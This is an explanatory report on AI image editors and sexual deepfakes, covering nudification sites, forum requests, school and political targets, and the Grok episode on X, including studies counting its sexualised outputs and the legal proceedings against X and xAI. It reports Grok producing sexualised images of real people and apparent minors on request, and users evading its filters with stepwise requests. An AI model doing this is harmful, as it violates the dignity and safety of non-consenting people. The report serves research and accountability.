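Each image token also has three numbers, which give its image, row and column. The first number is 0 for the output and 1 for the photo, so the model can tell the two apart while each keeps its own layout. Batifol and colleagues tried the stacked arrangement too, but it did worse in their early experiments.

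The model uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a picture *x* with noise *ε* to get (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*, and the network learns to predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from picture to noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and moves in the opposite direction. Batifol and colleagues started with a text-to-image model and trained it further on millions of examples of related images with instructions. Such a model usually needs 50 to 250 runs of the network to generate a picture, but they trained a version that needs fewer and produces a picture of about one megapixel in 3 to 5 seconds.

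One example from Batifol and colleagues starts with a photo of a woman whose face is partly covered. In response to three typed requests, the model removes the object, shows her taking a selfie in Freiburg and covers the street with snow. The model had to invent the part of her face that was hidden. In another example, slightly rewording a successful request produced a visibly different woman. The researchers work for Black Forest Labs, which makes the model, and in their own tests it preserved faces better than its competitors did.

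Its successor, FLUX.2, can combine up to ten pictures and edit images of up to four megapixels, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). One version has open weights and 32 billion parameters, and a compressed form runs on consumer graphics cards. In January 2026 the company added a family of smaller models that can generate a picture on such a card in less than a second, according to the code page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*.

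*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect photos from editing, independently tested how reliably FLUX.2 edits unprotected ones. Its benchmark includes 150 requests to put the subject of a single picture into a new scene. Google's Gemini model generated candidate requests, and the researchers curated them by hand. An edit counted as a success if it met the request, kept the subject's identity and had no flaws that made it unconvincing. Human raters judged 133 of the 150 edits (88.67%) successful. Since 100 of the requests were for defamatory or violent scenes, FLUX.2 must have carried out at least 83 of those. A second open-weight editor, FIBO-Edit, succeeded in 58.67% of cases. The people in the source pictures were AI-generated, to avoid harming anyone real, so success rates on ordinary snapshots could differ.

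Grebe and colleagues write that such edits already enable harassment and blackmail. They also note that a company can refuse requests on its own service, but that anyone can run an open-weight editor at home without those checks.

This table compares what a user has to supply for each kind of model:

| Model | What the user supplies | What it made unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | A face photo and a preset label | A separate network for each kind of change |
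| StarGAN v2 | A face photo, plus a reference photo or random numbers | Labels for each hairstyle, beard or age |
| DeepFaceLab | Two videos and hours of training | Much of the technical skill |
| SimSwap | One photo of the person and a picture to put the face in | Many photos and training for each person |
| InstructPix2Pix | A photo and a typed request | Preset attributes, marked areas and full descriptions |
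| FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 | A photo and a typed request | An existing picture of the wanted scene or pose |

### How far does the misuse record lead back to StarGAN?

None of the research described so far links StarGAN to a real victim. Baek and colleagues used it to test protective perturbations because its code is public and earlier studies of such defences used it widely. These are good reasons to choose a test model, since they make results comparable, but they don't show which tools abusers use.

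The researchers didn't look for cases of abuse, so their work can't show that there were none. Someone running StarGAN at home might leave no trace, and a victim may never learn which model produced a picture. Still, the documented abuse appears to come from other tools, mainly face-swapping programs, nudification tools and instruction-based editors. StarGAN would be a poor substitute for these because it can't add a body or a scene.

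One can still argue that models like StarGAN were steps towards the abusive tools. De Mitri and colleagues trace a line from the paired translation of Isola and colleagues through CycleGAN to StarGAN and StarGAN v2. StarGAN showed that a single network could make many different changes to a face when given the photo and a description of the change. FLUX.1 Kontext also takes a photo and a description, but the description is now a sentence. The researchers also published their code and trained models, which made it easier for others to build on the work.

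The technical record mostly supports the other view, that StarGAN and the later tools only share methods. The original deepfake autoencoder wasn't a GAN, and Li and colleagues report that a later project, FaceSwap-GAN, added the adversarial loss. SimSwap and StarGAN v2 both use AdaIN, but that technique comes from earlier research on artistic style transfer, and the original StarGAN didn't use it. Brooks and colleagues cite Isola and colleagues and CycleGAN among their 72 references, but not StarGAN.

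StarGAN probably helped make face editing a popular research subject, and StarGAN v2 builds on it directly. But neither the early face swaps nor the first instruction-based editor seems to have depended on it, so similar tools would probably exist without it. Finding StarGAN's code or trained parameters in a tool that people have used for abuse would be stronger evidence that it played a direct role.

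## Who makes sexual images of real people with these tools, and who is targeted?

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who began posting pornographic videos in late 2017 in which he had put famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the forum for these videos to 2 November 2017, and it soon drew several thousand visitors. In January 2018 another member released FakeApp, a program that made the videos far easier to produce, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. In VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, a reporter who covered the forum from the start recalls that every enthusiast soon seemed to be making the videos, with varying success.

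Most early targets were celebrities, probably because face-swapping programs then needed a lot of footage. But members also began to share videos of high school girlfriends and other private people, according to VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI Assisted Porn*.

Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes, a website devoted to such videos, took its place. Its rules allowed only celebrities as targets, and members could pay for custom videos. It was the best-known site of its kind when it closed in May 2025, after a service provider dropped it. To check whether the closure reduced the supply, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sites for 48 weeks. They used each site's ordinary pornography categories to estimate how much synthetic material people would have posted without the closure.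 None of the three sites showed a lasting fall, and activity rose above the estimate on all of them. On one site the rise began before the closure, so users leaving MrDeepFakes can't explain all of it. That site's section for fakes already held 104,418 posts, more than twice the 48,734 on MrDeepFakes when researchers measured it.

### DeepNude and the 95% figure

DeepNude, released in June 2019, needed only a photo of a clothed woman to produce a fake nude, unlike a face-swapping program. Its anonymous developer told Motherboard, VICE's technology site, that he had based it on pix2pix, the software that Isola and colleagues published with their work on image-to-image translation. This is the most direct known link between that work and sexual abuse, and it involves pix2pix, not StarGAN. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, notes in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools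 Ecosystem* (2026) that DeepNude worked only on female bodies because its training data contained no others. The developer withdrew the program within days, but copies kept circulating.

The often repeated claim that over 95% of deepfakes are pornographic comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection software. Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The count covered only videos the company could find in 2019, when most deepfakes were face swaps and whole websites existed to collect the pornographic ones. It left out still images and anything people shared privately. People now use AI to make and edit images for many everyday purposes, so the 96% figure doesn't show what share of AI images is pornographic today.

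### The nudification business

Nudification tools have since become a business with subscriptions, discounts and sales commissions. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. They found the sites through advocacy organisations and articles that rank such tools, then recorded what each one offered, screen by screen. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so their results describe what the sites advertise, not how well the tools work.

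Of the 20 sites, 19 specialised in undressing women. Eighteen offered to do it automatically, and nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Only ten mentioned that the user needs the consent of the person in the photo, and three of those did so only in the terms of service. None checked for consent. The cheapest paid plans averaged $0.31 per image, and the lowest price was $0.06.

Eight sites paid outside promoters a share of the revenue from new customers, between 25% and 50% where they disclosed it. One site in ISD's sample claims to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million, and an article by Gibson's team for USENIX, a computing association, mentions another site that claims over 100,000 users a day. Both figures come from the sites' own marketing.

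Gibson and colleagues also found that five sites sold other businesses access to their models, so sites with different names may run the same software. ISD examined 28 high-traffic sites closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each appeared to have a single operator. There are therefore fewer businesses than sites.

Three visitor counts suggest a growing market but are hard to compare. The first is by the analysis company Graphika and is cited by ISD. The second comes from ISD's *The Ecosystem of Nonconsensual Intimate Deepfake Tools Online*.

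| Count | Sites | Monthly visitors | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | over 24 million | 0.71 million |
| ISD, May 2025 | 31 | almost 21 million | 0.68 million |
| ISD, December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | 0.22 million |

The total nearly doubled between the last two rows, but ISD counted almost six times as many sites. Someone who visits three sites probably also counts three times. The 181 sites include face-swapping programs, image editors and clothes changers that have innocent uses, so 40.1 million isn't the number of people making synthetic intimate images. Demand is still clearly large, since the busiest site alone had over 9 million visitors a month.

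The trade also operates on the messaging service Telegram, where ISD found at least 36 nudification bots, automated accounts that return an altered version of a photo. Two public channels for sharing the results had about 74,000 members each.

People with more technical skill can avoid these services by running open-weight models on their own computers. They often add a LoRA, a small file that adapts a model to reproduce one person's face or body. According to ISD, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate real people since late 2022. Most are not openly labeled as sexual, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) raises the possibility that uploaders disguise a sexual purpose to comply with the hosting sites' rules.

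*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar pattern in paid requests on one such site. Of 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 concerned women, but only 24 were openly sexual. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of sexual AI work on a mainstream freelance site, 82.8% of which included features that make deepfakes possible. Many of the sellers aimed their work at adult subscription sites, where some of the people shown may have consented.

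### Who asks, who makes and who teaches

Customers of nudification websites leave little public trace, but requests on 4chan, an anonymous message board, are public. Two research teams have used these requests to study who wants such images and who supplies them.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of posts from a 4chan board for adult requests, from late January to early March 2026. The researchers used software to sort 49,874 images and videos by whether they were sexual, whether AI had made or altered them, and whether they showed a celebrity. This left 24,105 synthetic items, about a third of them videos. Of the synthetic items, 55.78% showed people who were not celebrities. The study counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the others had no real public profile.

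The percentage counts items rather than people, and one woman can appear in many images. Cui and colleagues compare it with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that users have moved from targeting public figures to targeting people they know. That shift is plausible, since one photo is now enough, but its size is doubtful because earlier research looked at places such as MrDeepFakes, which didn't allow private people as targets. The celebrity classifier also got only 88 of 100 test images right, and if most of its errors were missed celebrities, the true share could be below half.

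The requests are stronger evidence. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 of them, and 74.75% targeted people who weren't celebrities. That majority is too large for that error rate to reverse.

Sixty-one users who posted under a name supplied about a fifth of all items, and one of them supplied 780. Some wanted recognition, while others used free images to advertise paid work. One user accepted requests only for images of private people, and some asked for the woman's name and how the requester knew her, which attached her identity to the image.

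In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn to make such images. They analysed the text of 282,154 posts from a long-running discussion on another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, and software then labelled the rest.

On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues found replies with an image or other material to only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. But people who asked how to make images could find guides, files and technical help from other users. Posts by these teachers made up only 1.3% of the total. Of the 71 named users who began posting their own images during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with a teacher. This doesn't prove that the teaching caused the change, since keen beginners would seek out teachers anyway. Over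 95% of posts were also anonymous, so the study couldn't follow the people who wrote them in this way.

The Reddit forums focused on the commercial tools instead. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one, and two-thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earns the person who posts it free credits. Much of the advertising therefore comes from ordinary users who want more free images. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments contained the word "consent."

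Medeiros and colleagues counted 6,098 requests for celebrities and only 190 for private people, almost the reverse of what Cui and colleagues found. One reason is that members of the discussion Medeiros and colleagues studied mainly traded models of famous women. The guides linked there led to 156 LoRA files of 141 female celebrities and no men. Another reason is that Medeiros and colleagues read only text, so they would miss a request that consisted of a stranger's photo and a few words. Neither board is a fair sample of all abuse, but Cui and colleagues looked at the photos, so their study gives a better idea of how exposed private people are.

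ISD analysed 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms and found sexual interest mixed with a wish to control or humiliate. Some users asked for images of sisters or cousins. One wanted pictures of a teacher to put her job at risk, and another planned to send a fake to a woman's group chat while she was in distress. These users posted publicly, and people who use a website privately may have other motives.

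### Schools and child sexual abuse material

In schools, the person who makes the image is often a classmate. Medeiros and colleagues cite a count of at least 600 victims in nearly 90 schools across 28 countries where students have used nudification tools on classmates since 2023. One North American case involved more than 60 alleged victims. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the count covers only reported cases and a school or family may have good reasons to keep a case quiet.

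When the student in the photo is under 18, the result may be CSAM even though the software invented the body. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material in the United States, received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate CSAM with AI, according to Medeiros and colleagues. This count can't be converted into a number of images or children, and it depends on how well companies detect such attempts and how many they report.

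Medeiros and colleagues also found references to minors in 4,153 of the 4chan posts they analysed. Most of these references were to adult celebrities whom users wanted to see as children, or to people close to the age of majority. The researchers reported the discussion to the Center.

### Women in politics

Politicians are easier to study than private people because researchers can start from a complete list of names. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project that found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes. After Shultz adjusted for age, prominence, party and other differences, women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected.

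Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, then did the same for all 720 members of the European Parliament. In late September 2026 they used Google to search for each name on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity photos or intrusive candid pictures. They report that 50 members, 46 women and four men, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or about one in six of the women. The second half of that phrase covers a lot:

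| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that were live | 8 |
| A "gateway" page that shows the member's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Another live page about the member, such as a forum request or a set of source photos | 11 |
| A search result with no content behind it any more, or perhaps ever | 37 |
| A search result from a website that has since been removed, for example after a seizure | 26 |

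The rows add up to 104 because one member can appear in several. All eight members in the first row are women, about 3% of the women in the Parliament. For some of the 37 members in the fourth row, a website may have used the politician's name to attract searches without having any image. "One in six" is therefore the share of women with any trace on these sites and should not be reported as the share with a fake nude online. Eight is a minimum, though, because the search could miss images on other sites, in private channels or on pages that Google doesn't list.

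The gateway pages deserve more attention because they give visitors both the photo and the tool, even though they may not contain any fake images.

*European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported a higher total from Parliament President Roberta Metsola, who told members in October that such websites had targeted 60 of them. The article doesn't explain the difference.

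### Why a fake image does harm

When Reddit closed the original forum, one member objected, "If they're clearly fake, what's the problem?", in a comment DW quoted in 2018. Eight years later, ISD found a 4chan user arguing similarly that a naked picture of something that never existed can't be illegal.

Research with victims suggests that sexual images can do harm even when they deceive nobody. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2021), McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand about image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both real and altered images. Many described a break between their lives before and after the abuse, and a lasting fear that the images could resurface at any time. They withdrew from other people, online and offline. A victim can experience all of this even when everyone around her knows that the picture is fake.

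Suppose a colleague makes a fake nude of Anna and sends it to the whole office, labeled "AI". Nobody is fooled, but her colleagues have still seen her face on a naked body. She has to work with them knowing this, and she can't tell who kept a copy. She also knows that one of them was willing to do this to her. Gibson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who writes that such videos "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities" even though they don't show a person's actual body.

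Many of the people who make these images seem to understand that a fake can hurt the person it shows even if nobody believes it. When X users had the chatbot Grok alter women's photos, they often posted the request as a reply to the woman's own picture, where she was likely to see it. ISD infers that they wanted her to know about the abuse and wanted more people to see it. Someone who wanted only to deceive others would have no reason to let her know.

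A fake sexual image can do more damage when someone, such as an employer or a parent, believes it is real. But an employer who suspects it is fake may still pass over an applicant whose name brings up nude images in a search, and a threat to publish the image works if the victim dreads people seeing it, even if they know it is fake.

There is less evidence on the effects of purely synthetic images than on those of real ones, and researchers still know little about whether the effects differ in strength or duration. Some of the effects reach beyond the individual. Shultz and colleagues cite a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. The survey also covered threats and insults, so it can't show how much fake images contributed.

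## What happened when X let users edit photos with Grok?

Until late 2025, someone who wanted a synthetic intimate image usually had to go to a website, bot or forum dedicated to them. Then X gave its users an instruction-based image editor that made such images in public. The editor was part of Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. Users prompt Grok by mentioning its account in a post, and its reply appears in the same public thread.

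xAI had already added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit. On X, requests to undress people increased throughout December. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photos, as The Independent reported, which made an existing practice much easier. Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the limits on Grok's image and video tools. On 31 December he shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the editor exploded.

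### One reply in place of four steps

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older way of making a synthetic intimate image into four steps. The user found a capable tool, obtained and uploaded a photo of the target, generated the image in private, and then posted it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and publishing was a separate decision. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply, because the tool was part of the network, the photo was often there already, and Grok's account published the result.

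Suppose Anna posts her beach photo on X. A stranger replies, tagging Grok and describing what she should be wearing. Grok's account then posts the altered picture in the same thread, where Anna and her friends can see it. The stranger doesn't need a nudification tool or a copy of the photo, and he doesn't need followers because Anna's can see the thread. Anyone who reads it also learns that such requests work.

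*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an early analysis for AI Forensics, describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as adding a ballet costume. Other users, apparently male, then asked for sexualised or degrading versions in the comments, and Grok produced them.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, nearly always by someone other than the original post's author. People therefore mostly used Grok under other people's posts, which is what made the abuse so easy. AI Forensics' later brief uses the 95.3% figure as evidence of how people targeted women, but the figure covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions. Only about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, and the figure doesn't show what share of the requests were abusive.

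### How many images did Grok make?

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article, used data from a company that collects posts on X to count the images posted by Grok's account. The account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women, which suggests about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were too.

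The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. An AI tool classified the sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and a spokesperson told South West Londoner that people had reviewed it too. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. The Center counted 12,995 such images in the sample, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case.

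The gap between 41% and 65% arises mostly because Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's total includes almost 2 million images of women, according to The Independent. That is at most 43% of everything Grok posted in that period. In Bouchaud's sample of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which also gives about 43%. The three teams therefore reached similar estimates for women, despite using different software and partly different dates. Most of the Center's other million images presumably show men, and some were probably jokes like Musk's picture of himself.

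In a fourth count, the researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that Oh put these at 85% of Grok's images. That implies a total of roughly 7,900 images an hour, but Conger and colleagues' total works out to about 20,000. Oh may have captured only part of the output or picked a quiet day, so the 85% deserves less weight than the other shares.

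| Who counted | Period | Images classified | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | about 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | not stated | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85% |

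None of these figures is a count of synthetic intimate images. The Center did not look at the requests, so its 3 million includes pictures of invented people that Grok generated from text alone and any pictures that people requested of themselves. Like the Center, the other teams classified finished pictures. The victims' complaints and the way people used Grok leave little doubt that a great many of the images showed real people who had not agreed, but nobody has established the exact number.

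Conger and colleagues compare the episode with MrDeepFakes, which held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted more than that number of sexualised images on an average day. This is a fair comparison of scale but not of severity, because many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear.

### Images of children

The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. Scaled up to the full 4.6 million images, this gives 23,338, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

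Vergnolle (2026) overstates the data in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* by writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition covers any child in swimwear, which is not illegal everywhere. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of them were not in minimal clothing. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of the Center's. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge, which may explain part of the difference.

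Better evidence that some of the material was criminal comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation whose analysts assess such images. In the Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the head of its hotline confirmed that analysts had found criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Users of a dark web forum said they had made it with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and the analysts thought this appeared to be true. The Foundation's statement doesn't estimate how many such images exist.

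X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on the site, according to Engadget. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

### X's restrictions and what testers found

X first limited the editor to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January depending on the report. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people in photos, and critics said X had turned the abuse into a premium feature.

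On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account any longer to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". However, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked edits of real people worldwide but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" and continued the investigation it had just opened.

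AI Forensics provides the best before-and-after comparison. Around half of the images in its first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Most of this fall seems to have happened before X announced its second restriction. X may have introduced the block before announcing it, or subscribers may have made fewer such requests after the practice became notorious.

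In the week after the restrictions were announced, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly did not respond to requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions applied only to X. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private, and *Wired* had already reported that the website's output was far more explicit than anything on X. Futurism noted that the website made these images for free while X was charging for the editor.

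AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed politicians or people who looked like minors. The conversations show that xAI's own service was still producing such material in January. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all use was sexual.

Five months later, the problem persisted, though it was smaller or less visible. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions.

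### The first systematic study

Fontana and colleagues studied what happened on X after the restrictions. They asked X for research access to its data in late 2025, but X refused. They then used ten accounts to view Grok's public replies at random times of day from 19 February to 27 March 2026, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041.

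Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that can read both text and images, flagged 2,643 conversations as ones where a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. One researcher then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the photo lowers the share to 2.94%. The other users might in theory have had consent, and the 57 might have been lying, but neither is likely to change the result much.

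To test the model, three researchers independently labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. The model found about 98% of the cases they identified, and the paper concludes that it probably missed few. That may be too optimistic. In a sample this size, 98% means that the model missed about one case, which must have been among the 100 unflagged conversations. If it also missed one in 100 of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations in the full collection, there would be about 470 more cases, and the true share would be close to 4%. A single miss is far too little to base an estimate on, but it shows that 3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

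The Center's figure of 65% of Grok's images and Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3% count different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. The Center would have counted a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether abuse rose or fell. X had announced a block on this kind of edit, but many evidently still got through. The cases occurred throughout the period, making up a few per cent of image conversations on most days and slightly over 6% on the worst day.

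Most requests changed an existing photo bit by bit. Of the confirmed conversations, 60.4% contained a request to make the person's clothes more revealing, 54.1% a request for a sexualised outfit and 42.2% a request to remove clothing or show more of the body. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change. Swimwear, a popular request in early January, appeared in only 5.2%. X's block may therefore have caught the best-known request but missed others with the same purpose. A filter that checks each request separately has trouble catching these, because a request to change somebody's clothes or pose can be innocent or abusive depending on the photo and the earlier conversation.

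The 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for 20.3% of them, about 34 each. Suspending those nine accounts might have prevented a fifth of the cases, though their owners could have opened new ones. But most users appeared only once, so suspensions alone would not have stopped the rest.

### Who the targets were

The model also described the people in the images. It found a single target in 85.9% of the conversations. Of all targets, it labeled 80.9% as feminine in appearance and 19.1% as masculine. Researchers checked samples of these labels and found that 99.5% were correct.

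Its answers about who the targets were are much less reliable:

| Role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

The model assigned the right role in only 52% of the checked cases, and the researchers often disagreed about who was a private individual. The true share of private individuals could therefore be higher or lower than 22.7%. Fontana and colleagues consider the figure conservative because some private people may be in the other categories, but some content creators may also be among the "private individuals". The data support the less precise claim that a substantial minority of targets had no public role, which agrees with Bouchaud's finding that Google's Gemini model recognised a public figure in only 6% of Grok's images.

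Even when users targeted famous people, they named many different ones, and few of them repeatedly. The two women they named most often each appeared in 28 conversations. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

### The company's defence

Musk and X blamed the users from the beginning. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. An X spokesperson told reporters the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. In July xAI sued one of its own customers, which AI companies rarely do. It accused a 67-year-old man in Texas of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026).

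xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Its most recent statement, which Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press, calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The company says that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

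This describes the later months better than the first weeks. By summer, some people needed guides to get around the restrictions. AI Forensics points out that in December and early January they needed no tricks, because Grok carried out simple, direct requests. The company could not easily have overlooked the results, since its own account was publishing them. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history, but he didn't mention the images.

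Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by *The Washington Post*, that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is correct, a lack of staff probably contributed. The team's size doesn't settle whether xAI neglected the safeguards or deliberately left them weak, which is part of what the lawsuits are about.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December for a sexualised image of two young girls, and announced a few days later that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". Some early coverage treated these posts as admissions, but a chatbot can produce an apology because a user asks for one. Unless somebody at xAI wrote or approved the posts, they are weak evidence of what the company knew.

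### Investigations and lawsuits

In January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and authorities in several other countries began to investigate. By early December 2026, none of the main cases had led to a published finding that X or xAI had broken the law.

| Proceeding | Start | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| France, criminal investigation | 2 January (deepfakes) | Investigating judges took over on 7 May |
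| Ofcom, United Kingdom | 12 January | Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October |
| California attorney general | 14 January | Investigation opened |
| European Commission | early 2026 | Still undecided on 3 December |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Lawsuits filed |

Ofcom is investigating whether X met its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. It tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In October it set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that unverified accounts had been able to see some age-restricted pornography and that X fixed this. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom is still investigating the central question of intimate images and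 CSAM, and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. AI Forensics sees a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act covers X but, in its view, not Grok's separate website and app. A ruling against X might therefore not affect the website and app, where testers found the most explicit images.

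The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because every version of it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, companies could no longer leave a built-in chatbot out of such reports. The EU's new ban on nudification tools took effect the week her article appeared, and she questions whether new rules help when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

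The French case covers more than Grok. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes it as an investigation into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation, which would make them suspects but would not be a finding of guilt.

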